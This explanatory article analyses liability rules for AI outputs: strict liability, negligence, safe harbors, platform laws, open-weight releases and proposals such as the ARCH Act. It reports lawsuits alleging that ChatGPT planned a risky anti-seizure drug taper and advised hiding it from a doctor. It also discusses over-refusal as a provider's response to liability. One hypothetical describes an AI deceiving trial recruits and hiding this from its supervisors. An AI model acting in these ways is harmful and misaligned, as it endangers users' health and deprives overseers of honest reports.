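# Strict liability for AI model outputs, safe harbors, and their effects on capability and openness

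## Who can be held liable for what a model produces

Liability law for AI outputs determines who pays when a model's output injures a person, damages property or ruins a reputation. An output may be text, an image, code or, when the model works as an agent, an action such as placing an order. A model's provider is the company or person that develops it and offers it to others, whether customers use it over the internet or download it. No country makes providers pay for every harm their models' outputs cause. Courts mostly apply older rules on careless conduct and unsafe products, while legislatures debate rules specific to AI.

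Much of the law on liability for AI outputs remains unsettled. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, listed several open questions, including who should be liable for harm from AI, how several companies should share that liability, and whether it should depend on fault. The agency left the answers to courts, regulators and legislatures. Plaintiffs have since brought these questions to court, including in cases over medical advice.

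The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan to cut her daily 400 milligrams of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine to zero in about 25 days, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Wan had worried that the drug was affecting her speech when she had to interview for a new job. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. In the chat logs, she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to doctors, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), which cites reporting by *The New York Times*. No court has yet ruled on the family's claims.

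Even the error in this case is hard to identify. The drug's US label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so a 25-day schedule is not obviously too short. The family's case relies mainly on allegations that ChatGPT sped up the reductions later, told her that her symptoms were part of recovery, and advised her not to tell her doctor about the taper.

### From training to injury

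In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain licenses a model from its provider and puts it into a customer app. A father asks the app how much liquid paracetamol to give a small child. It replies with a dose several times too high, and the child suffers liver damage.

Months earlier, the provider chose the training data, which may have included web pages with wrong doses. It then trained the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and decided how the model should handle medical questions. It may be impossible to tell where the wrong figure came from, because a model can also produce a plausible number that appears in no source.

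The pharmacy is the deployer, the company that builds a product on someone else's model. It wrote the standing instructions that the model receives along with every question. It could have connected the app to a database of approved doses but did not. The host is the cloud company that ran the computers, and it had no reason to read the exchange. The father is the user, who typed the question and gave the medicine without checking the leaflet in the box.

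Sometimes the person harmed is someone other than the user. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to the summary of Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson, notes that if a user gets around the safeguards, a provider could argue that elaborate prompting or fine-tuning by someone else broke the causal link between its own work and the harm.

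One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells the product, so the Wan family does not have to distinguish provider from deployer. The parents in the pharmacy case would probably sue both companies, and each would blame the other. Companies made similar arguments in their comments to NTIA. Salesforce, which sells customizable AI tools to businesses, wrote that the customer decides how to use them and is responsible for that choice. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, wanted laws that make AI labs, providers and the businesses using AI jointly culpable. The companies' positions match their places in the chain, which is a reason to read them as bargaining. Several other commenters proposed a neutral-sounding test that puts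 liability on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. This does not settle the pharmacy case, because the provider could have tested its model on children's doses and the pharmacy could have connected the database.

### What a provider controls, and what it gives up with the weights

A provider's control over a model depends heavily on how it releases the model. If it runs the model as a hosted service, every question passes through its own computers. In an open-weight release, the provider publishes the weights (the trained numerical parameters that make the model work), so anyone can run and modify a copy elsewhere.

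| What shapes the dose answer | Hosted service | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider decides, and can retrain | The provider decides until release; afterwards anyone can fine-tune a copy |
| Filters on questions and answers | The provider runs them on every exchange | The provider can supply filters, but whoever runs the copy can switch them off |
| Access | The provider can require an account, proof of age or a professional license | Anyone with the files can use the model; license terms hold only if someone enforces them |
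| Monitoring | The provider can log chats and notice repeated danger signs | The provider sees nothing of private use |
| Correction | The provider can change or withdraw the model for everyone | The provider can issue a better version, but old copies keep working |

The last row already matters in court. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the Wan suit by saying that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company had retired GPT-4o, the model in the case, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. A provider of open weights cannot say that a model it has released is no longer available. It is still responsible for its own choices before release, including the training data, the tests and the decision to publish, but people disagree about how far it should also be responsible for what others do to the model afterwards.

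### Five rules and one wrong dose

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The child's parents would have to prove that the app gave the figure, that the father relied on it, and that the overdose damaged the liver. The provider could not defend itself by showing that it had tested ten thousand dosing questions. Taken to its limit, the rule would make the provider liable even for a correct dose that set off a rare allergy, since that harm also followed from an output.

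Defect liability depends on whether the product was defective, however careful the maker was. The parents must show that the chatbot was less safe than the law requires, perhaps because the model answered from memory when it could have looked up the dose, or because the app carried no adequate warning. In design cases, American courts often ask whether the maker had a safer design available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker behaved reasonably. American lawyers call this rule "strict product liability," a label that can mislead because the plaintiff must still prove a defect. The rule applies only to products, and a provider may argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of expression. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, classifying a chatbot as a product exposes its provider to a body of law that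 some call "highly punitive."

Under negligence, a provider is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The parents would win if, for example, the provider's own tests had turned up frequent errors in children's doses and it had released the model anyway. If it had tested thoroughly, fixed what it found and warned its customers, they would lose, even though the dose was wrong and the child is ill. The company holds much of the evidence, and NTIA observed that people may struggle to prove, or even to recognize, that an AI system led to their injury. A long chat log provides some of that evidence. The Wan family can argue that 158 questions about the same taper gave OpenAI many chances to step in.

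Plaintiffs can combine these theories in one suit. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died in May 2025 from a mixture of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for the nausea that kratom caused, as Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports. Their complaint alleges strict liability, negligence, unlicensed practice of medicine and unfair competition, according to Law360's *Parents Claim ChatGPT's Advice Led To 19-Year-Old's Drug Overdose, Death* (2026). In another case against OpenAI, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) challenges the product's design and warnings under both strict product liability and negligence.

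A safe harbor is protection that a defendant earns by meeting stated conditions. A statute might excuse a provider from damages for wrong doses if the provider had passed a standard test of dosing questions and corrected reported errors within a week. If a child fell ill three days after an error was reported, the parents would recover nothing from a provider that met these conditions, though they could still sue the pharmacy unless the statute also protected deployers. A provider that missed a condition would lose the protection, but the parents would still have to win under whatever ordinary rule applied. Few of the people who wrote to NTIA discussed safe harbors. Of those who did, some doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause, and a number wanted one for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

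Immunity applies whether or not the defendant took precautions. If the parents' claim were covered by the immunity, it would fail even if the provider had known about the wrong dose for a year and not corrected it. A legislature can still limit the immunity by excluding certain harms, kinds of claim or defendants.

### Every harmful output, or only catastrophes

Each of these rules can cover a wide or a narrow class of harm. A rule for every harmful output would cover a wrong dose, a false accusation or a faulty line of code. A rule limited to catastrophic harm would apply only above a threshold, such as a set number of deaths or amount of damage, so the parents in the pharmacy case would get nothing. Such a rule would apply if a model helped someone spread a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

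The two kinds of rule also affect providers differently. Dosing errors recur, so a provider can estimate their yearly cost and an insurer can set a premium. A catastrophe may never happen, or may cost more than the company owns. A company that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and the part beyond its assets does not deter it. Legislatures can combine the rules, applying strict liability above the threshold and negligence below it. A call for "strict liability for AI" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which harms it covers.

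### Three laws written for online platforms

Safe harbors and immunity have long protected online companies that carry what other people post. Suppose the father had found the wrong dose in a stranger's message on a web forum.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives the forum immunity. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message because Prodigy screened its message boards with software and volunteers. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* describes Section 230 as Congress's answer to that ruling. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects the service when it removes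 material in good faith. The forum keeps its immunity even if it leaves the wrong dose up after a complaint, while the stranger who posted it remains liable. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or certain sex-trafficking claims. It also doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and lawyers dispute how that applies to model-generated text. Plaintiffs who challenge a platform's design rather than the posts on it have had mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*.

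Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is a safe harbor for copyright only, so it would not protect a forum in a case about a medicine dose. It protects services that transmit, temporarily store, host or link to material from having to pay for their users' infringements. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the procedure. A copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy. To keep its protection, the host must remove the copy quickly and tell the user who posted it. If that user sends a counter-notice, the host must put the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has gone to court. The host must also close the accounts of repeat infringers and act when infringement is apparent even without a notice ("red flag" knowledge), but it need not search for infringements. A host may ignore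 a notice and give up the protection, but the copyright owner must still prove infringement to collect anything.

The EU's Digital Services Act extends the conditional approach to illegal content of every kind. Under Article 6, which Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services* reproduces, a host is not liable for what a user stores as long as it does not know that the content is illegal, or removes it quickly once it knows. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A complaint about the stranger's message could thus expose the forum to liability in Europe, but only if the message breaks some law, and a message that gives a mistaken dose may not. The Act keeps the EU's ban on general duties to monitor, and a host does not lose its protection by looking for illegal content on its own initiative, as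 Keller and Barata explain in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Platforms must also tell users when they take content down and offer them an appeal. Fines for breaking the Act can in principle reach 6% of annual revenue.

### Four ways a provider may respond

A provider that expects to pay damages when its model gives a wrong dose can change what it offers everyone, including the many people who would have received a correct answer. It can train the model to decline dosing questions, which is over-refusal when an answer would have done more good than harm. It can gate access, reserving such answers for verified adults, paying customers or clinicians. It can keep the weights private, because it cannot correct a copy on someone else's computer. It can also spend more on safety, by paying for better tests and a link to a drug database, or spend less, by avoiding medical products and the work that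 would have made them safer.

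## How each liability rule changes a provider's choices: a worked example

Suppose a free chatbot receives many questions like the father's, and its provider must decide whether the model should answer them. The numbers in this example are invented, and different numbers would change the results.

Suppose an average answer is worth $2.00 to the user and other people (B) and earns the provider two cents (r) after the cost of running the model. One answer in a million (p) contains an error that causes $500,000 of harm (h), so the expected harm (ph) is 50 cents per answer. Society therefore gains $1.50 per answer on average. The provider's two cents don't change that total because they are a transfer from users or advertisers.

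A strictly liable provider would earn two cents per answer and pay an average of 50 cents in damages, so it would do better by refusing than by losing an average of 48 cents. It refuses whenever r < ph, but society is better off without the answer only when B < ph. The provider therefore refuses answers that would benefit society whenever expected harm is between two cents and $2.00. With harm of $500,000, that range covers every error rate between one in 25 million and one in 250,000.

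The provider could charge more instead. It would break even at 50 cents an answer, or $50 a month for someone who asks 100 such questions a month. A hospital might pay that. Free users pay nothing, so the provider couldn't recover the cost from them and would end free access first.

Paying customers may lose less than the increase in price. The economist Steven Shavell worked through this case in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using restaurants and food poisoning. Strict liability raises the price of a meal by the expected cost of the poisonings, but that money compensates diners who fall ill. The argument holds only for losses that money can make up for, and Shavell excludes the risk of death.

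Under negligence, a court that weighs everything correctly would find the answer reasonable, since it does more good than harm and, so far, there is no safer way to give it. The provider therefore gives the answer and owes nothing, and the family of the one child in a million who is harmed bears the $500,000 loss. Defect liability gives the same result where courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, but the provider is more likely to lose where they ask what an ordinary consumer would expect.

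If the error rate rises tenfold, to one in 100,000, the expected harm is $5.00, more than the answer is worth. A strictly liable provider still refuses to answer. A provider facing negligence now refuses too, because an accurate court would call the answer unreasonable. An immune provider keeps answering and earns two cents each time, at a net cost to society of $3.00 per answer. A safe harbor would have the same effect as immunity if its conditions did not limit how often the model may err.

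### A safeguard that costs one cent

Suppose the error rate is again one in a million, but the provider can check every dose against a drug database. The check costs one cent per answer and prevents 99% of the harm. Expected harm falls from 50 cents to half a cent per answer, and society's gain rises from $1.50 to about $1.98.

| Rule | Provider's best choice before the safeguard exists | Provider's best choice afterwards |
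|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Refuse (answering loses 48 cents) | Buy it and answer (earns 0.5 cents) |
| Negligence, court knows of the safeguard | Answer (earns 2 cents) | Buy it and answer (earns 1 cent) |
| Negligence, court does not know of it | Answer (earns 2 cents) | Skip it and answer (earns 2 cents) |
| Safe harbor, safeguard on the list of conditions | Answer (earns 2 cents) | Buy it and answer (earns 1 cent) |
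| Safe harbor, safeguard not on the list | Answer (earns 2 cents) | Skip it and answer (earns 2 cents) |
| Immunity | Answer (earns 2 cents) | Skip it and answer (earns 2 cents) |

Strict liability works well here because nobody outside the company has to know about the safeguard. The provider can decide by looking at its own income and costs. It earns 2 cents, spends 1 cent on the check and pays 0.5 cents for the remaining harm, which leaves half a cent. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that owns an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm may replace the crane because it will pay for any accident. Under negligence, it may keep the crane, knowing that a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a new one was clearly needed. A provider that knows of a useful filter nobody has written about is in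 a similar position.

The safe harbor works only as well as its list of safeguards, and only if providers face liability outside it. If courts don't know about the safeguard either, the provider would owe nothing outside the safe harbor and has no reason to spend money on qualifying.

However, strict liability produces this good result only if the safeguard prevents more than 98% of the harm, because the provider has just one cent per answer left to cover the remaining harm after paying for the check. At 97%, the provider would lose half a cent per answer and go back to refusing, even though society would still gain more than $1.97 from each answer. Under a negligence rule, the provider would buy the 97% safeguard if courts knew of it, and would keep answering.

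Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar tension in a fuller model, where one provider sells access to several competing firms and all of them can pay for extra safety training. Making the provider liable for accidents, on top of what the firms already bear, raises the return on prevention but also lowers everyone's profits, which weakens the reason to invest. Liability increases safety investment when training can remove most of the harm, but can reduce investment when much of the harm would remain however well the AI was trained.

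Tsoy also considers a law that only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider. Safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher access fees. If so, the dispute between providers and deployers in their NTIA comments matters less for safety than it seems. The result assumes that both sides bargain freely and can pay what they owe, and the model leaves out catastrophic harm.

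### How carefully to answer, and how often

The safeguard is a form of care, which is what the provider does to make each answer safer. The number of answers is the provider's activity level. Shavell introduced this distinction to explain a weakness of negligence, using the example of driving. Under negligence, a motorist who drives carefully owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so he has no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive on a whim. Under strict liability, he would pay for every accident, so he would drive only when the trip was worth that cost too.

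Suppose the chatbot, with the safeguard in place, gives a billion dosing answers a month. About ten people still suffer harm, for a total of $5 million. Under negligence, the careful provider pays none of this, so its prices don't reflect the harm. An app might regenerate dosing advice every time someone opens a page, producing answers that nobody reads. Strict liability would add half a cent to the cost of each answer and discourage this waste.

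Half a cent is a small distortion, but without the safeguard it would be 50 cents. The $2.00 value is also only an average, since some dosing answers may prevent a trip to the emergency room while others satisfy idle curiosity. A court that approves of answering dosing questions in general will not distinguish between them. A price of 50 cents would discourage some idle questions, but it would also drive away people who need the answer and can't pay.

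Users affect the risk too. If the father carelessly failed to read the leaflet, a defense of contributory negligence would reduce or bar his own claim. But he also chooses how often to rely on a chatbot for medicine doses. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether it matters more to restrain providers or users.

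Care and activity are not always easy to tell apart. When expected harm was $5.00, the provider stopped answering under the negligence rule only because the court treated answering itself as careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot stop an activity this way for advanced AI, because courts look for missing precautions and do not ask whether the activity should have gone ahead. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can treat releasing a dangerous model as a failure of care. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If Weil is right, a provider under the negligence rule would behave like an immune one at the higher error rate.

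### Benefits that the provider cannot collect

Under strict liability, the provider refused in the first case because it collected only two cents of the $2.00 benefit. The other $1.98 is an external benefit, meaning value that nobody pays the provider for. If the provider could collect the full $2.00, r would equal B, and a strictly liable provider would answer exactly when answering made society better off.

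Charging users closes only part of the gap. Suppose 40 cents of the answer's $2.00 benefit goes to the person asking and $1.60 to others, such as a child who recovers sooner or a clinic spared an unnecessary visit. If any harm would fall on a third person, the answer is worth only 40 cents to the user, who will not pay the 50 cents the provider needs. The provider then withholds the answer even from its paid service, although giving it would have left society $1.50 better off.

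In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on two factors, external benefits and how far people impose risks on one another, as drivers do. In the chatbot example, these factors seem to favor different rules. The child poses no risk to the provider, which favors strict liability, but the $1.98 in benefits that the provider doesn't collect favors negligence. Ramakrishnan bases much of his case for negligence on such benefits.

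In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidizing activities that benefit others. In the example, a subsidy of just over 48 cents per dosing answer would be enough to make the provider answer. The subsidy would have to depend on the answers given. If the provider instead received a $10 million research grant, it would still lose 48 cents on the next dosing answer, so it would take the grant and still refuse. A government would therefore need to know which kinds of answers are worth subsidizing, and by how much.

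### The same answer from an open-weight model

Now suppose the provider publishes the weights, and people use their own copies for 100 million dosing questions. At the original error rate, about 100 people suffer harm and the expected liability is $50 million. The answers are worth $200 million, so society gains $150 million. The provider earns nothing per use. If strict liability covers harm from other people's copies, the provider will publish only if it expects more than $50 million from other benefits, such as sales of related services or an easier time recruiting engineers.

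An open-weights provider can't raise the price of a free download or cap use at 100 million answers if the model proves popular. If a hosted provider discovers the dosing error after 10 million answers, it has incurred $5 million in expected liability and can fix the model that day. With open weights, avoiding the remaining $45 million depends on whether the people running the model install the corrected version.

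A safeguard trained into the weights would help as long as people left it in place. Expected liability would be $500,000 if every copy kept the safeguard, but $10.4 million if a fifth of all uses came from copies without it. Almost all of the $10.4 million would come from those copies.

Under negligence, by contrast, a court would judge the decision to publish the weights. The provider would owe nothing for later injuries if the expected benefits outweighed the harm and it had included the safeguards it reasonably could. Businesses that use the weights would be liable for their own negligence. This may lead to less safety work overall. In Tsoy's model, firms that rely on an open-weight model with only basic safety training must do the rest themselves, and they generally end up with less safety training in total than firms that share the benefit of one provider's training.

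### Harm larger than the company

So far the provider could always pay for the harm it caused. Suppose instead that it has $100 billion in assets and is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The provider can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If the release would earn $3 billion, a strictly liable provider goes ahead, even if the benefits to everyone else are far less than the expected harm.

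Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a shortage of assets distorts both how much of an activity injurers engage in and how much care they take. Suppose a precaution costs $800 million and halves the chance of disaster, reducing expected harm by $5 billion. A strictly liable provider would skip it, because it would save only $500 million in expected liability. Under negligence, the provider would take the precaution if courts treated that as sufficient care, because it would then escape liability altogether and save the full $1 billion. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence. But if the precaution cost $2 billion, the provider would skip it under either rule.

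Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to the size of a disaster. A strictly liable company with less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a release that risks $1 trillion of damage over a more profitable one that risks $5 trillion, because either disaster would bankrupt it. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) challenge the standard view that negligence does better in these conditions. They argue that in more realistic versions of the model, negligence may produce less care than strict liability.

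The problem also arises with harms smaller than catastrophes. A shell company with $5,000 could offer the dosing chatbot under strict liability and treat each $500,000 injury as a $5,000 one. Its expected cost would be half a cent per answer, so it would answer without paying for the safeguard. A strict rule could thus drive a wealthy provider out of medical questions and leave them to a company that couldn't pay for the injuries it caused.

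Lawmakers can respond in several ways, and Shavell finds drawbacks in each. They can require liability insurance, which companies have little reason to buy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium for $1 trillion of cover would pay for losses that the $100 billion provider would never bear. Compulsory cover makes the company pay for the full expected harm through its premium, but only if the insurer could pay such a claim. It also improves care only if insurers can see how careful the company is. If they can't, an insured provider may take less care than an uninsured one, because the uninsured provider risks its own assets.

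Lawmakers can also require providers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) finds that this reduces excessive activity but shuts out some parties whose activity would have been worthwhile. A company excluded by the requirement may have enough to cover the expected harm of its product, but not the worst accident. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on the provider's wealth, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

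### What the model leaves out

Legal costs alone could reverse the result for negligence. Shavell's 1980 comparison assumes that running the legal system costs nothing, and so did the example above. Suppose every injury leads to a lawsuit that costs the provider $100,000 to defend. That adds ten cents to the cost of each answer, five times what the provider earns from it, so the provider would refuse to answer even if it won every case. To keep answering without the safeguard, it would have to hold its average defense cost below $20,000 per injury, which makes early dismissal of weak claims very important under negligence.

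Courts also make mistakes. If they wrongly found the provider negligent in more than 4% of the injury cases, its expected liability would exceed two cents and it would again refuse. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even small errors, equally likely in either direction, substantially distort how much care people take under the usual negligence formula. The safeguard makes the provider much less vulnerable to such errors because it leaves few injuries to sue over.

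Reputation, by contrast, gives even an immune provider a reason to prevent injuries. If each injury cost the company more than about $10,100 in lost business, the one-cent safeguard would pay for itself without any lawsuit. That depends on customers hearing about the injuries. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence suits can help inform them, since plaintiffs who must prove fault have more reason to uncover and publicize what a company knew.

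Many harms never lead to a claim, because the victim does not sue or never learns that a model was involved. If only one injured person in a hundred sued successfully, a strictly liable provider's expected cost would fall from 50 cents to half a cent. The provider would then answer the dosing questions but leave out the safeguard. Before the safeguard existed, answering would have been better for society than refusing, since the missing lawsuits would have offset the benefits the provider could not collect. Once the safeguard is available, leaving it out causes 99 avoidable injuries in every 100 million answers.

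## The case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability argue that the companies developing advanced AI bear little of the risk they create. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers of the most capable models (frontier models) expose strangers to dangers such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon. Economists call a cost imposed on others a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever causes it. A tax works well for carbon dioxide, because every ton adds about the same risk and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks that the danger added by one decision at an AI lab, by contrast, is hard to estimate in advance, but that after an injury a court can often trace the harm to a particular system and the company behind it. He therefore wants companies to pay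 for the harm itself through tort law, which compensates people for injuries.

### What a victim would no longer have to prove

In a negligence case, the victim has to name a precaution the company should have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the usual training and testing before releasing a model, but someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. He expects the company would owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards would probably fail. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat the release itself as careless, but that would help these victims only if they could prove what the engineers knew.

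The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that a few labs hold the evidence about training and safety choices: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." This overstates the problem a little, since American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents once their suit survives an early motion to dismiss. They would still have to use those documents to identify a precaution the company failed to take, and pay experts to explain it.

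Strict liability removes only the dispute over fault. Bowen Wan's family would no longer need to show that a reasonable company would have stopped the taper. They would still have to prove that the taper caused her death, and some people with epilepsy die suddenly even when they take their medicine as prescribed.

Weil's case also depends on who knows most about the risk. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, Anthropic opposed rules that would prescribe particular safety techniques, partly because researchers were still working out the best practices. It preferred to hold companies liable after an actual catastrophe if their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil agrees that the labs understand their systems better than any regulator. But he replies that if nobody yet knows which practices are good enough, a company can follow all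 of them and still release a dangerous model. Sometimes the responsible choice is to wait until the techniques improve, and a company has a reason to wait if it must pay for the harm even when it followed best practice.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards that no court has heard of, like the drug-database check in the dosing example, so strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for new ones. Weil notes that the critics he is answering, including Ramakrishnan, concede this advantage. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

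Weil doubts that such a rule would slow useful innovation. He argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the risks and continue. That holds only when the developer collects enough of the benefit, which the developer of the free dosing chatbot did not. Weil would use subsidies to make up the shortfall.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

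Compensation alone does little to deter a company from risking far more harm than it could pay for, and some disasters would leave no working court to sue in. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages on top of compensation when a smaller injury shows that the company risked much greater harm.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

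With a $2 billion award, the company pays for the full risk only if every deployment this dangerous leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a company deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. To restore the incentive, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company. Weil recognizes this limit. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

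A company might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the chance of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research. He would make the award much larger for the kinds of failure whose prevention does more to make a catastrophe less likely.

Current law is also an obstacle, because courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical-trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. It is also very hard to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil points out that regulators face the same problem, and that a jury at least has one real failure to study.

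He would therefore have legislatures change the rules in advance and require insurance coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would charge for the risk from deployment onward, and a developer that could neither get coverage nor raise enough capital of its own could not deploy. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Weil, lists the same package of strict liability, scaled insurance and punitive damages.

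### Dynamite, tigers and nuclear power

American courts already apply strict liability to a small group of "abnormally dangerous" activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays when debris hits a passerby, however careful it was, and the owner of a pet tiger pays when it bites someone. The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about a reservoir that flooded a neighbor's mine. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, tells courts to weigh six factors:

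- how high the risk of some harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI pass this test. She compares AI to nuclear energy, whose creators also admitted they didn't fully understand how much harm it could do. Negligence depends on which dangers a developer should have foreseen, she reasons, and a court will struggle to decide that if the developer can't predict what its system will do. She limits the claim to injuries to people, land and belongings, and to AI tools whose use is abnormally dangerous.

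The tool Henson tests is a widely used program that picks patients for extra medical care and favored White patients over Black ones. The harm is serious, but the choice is surprising because developers can often find such a bias by testing and reduce it by redesigning the program, which counts against strict liability under the third factor. The nuclear comparison fits better where a model could help cause mass deaths and no known safeguard reliably prevents that. For AI, Henson would also drop the factors about common use and location, so her argument is partly a proposal to change the doctrine.

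Her model for paying victims is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all operators contribute up to a limit. After an accident that qualifies as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," operators give up their defenses, and victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability.

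Weil rejects the cap because it leaves the public bearing the worst risks, which are the ones he most wants developers to reduce. He argues that the cap does make sense if the aim is to compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

### The ARCH Act: a rule for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a July 2026 model bill for US states. It classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would therefore have to pay for all catastrophic harm the model causes, regardless of fault, and could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own or against its design.

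Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The last category has no numerical threshold, so courts would have to decide, for example, how long a power cut must last to count. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The Act could therefore cover ordinary outputs. In the dosing example, a billion answers a month without the database check would harm about 1,000 people, and if the injuries were substantial, the provider would cross the 500-person threshold within weeks.

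A single family would find this route difficult. The Act lets a person sue for "catastrophic harm," so the parents of one injured child would apparently have to prove that the same developer's models had seriously injured at least 499 other people that year. Much of the evidence would be in the company's own logs, so the family would face the same problem of proof that the Act was meant to solve.

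The Act covers a developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The figure is in brackets so that each state can set its own. The developer must also have a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm, but that model need not be the one trained in that run. The institute's two-page summary instead applies the cut-off to the model itself. Under the bill's wording, a company that has once trained a very large model is also liable for its smaller ones. A company that reached the same capabilities with less computing would not be covered, so the cut-off will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

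If one frontier developer trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, and the result helps an attacker disable a hospital network, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the victims can collect full damages from either. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other, based on how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights stays liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

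The Act exempts everyone further down the chain, including businesses that deploy the model, resellers, cloud hosts, end users and universities, unless they belong to the same company group as the developer. The exemption covers only claims under the Act, so a pharmacy that carelessly gave customers wrong doses could still be sued for negligence.

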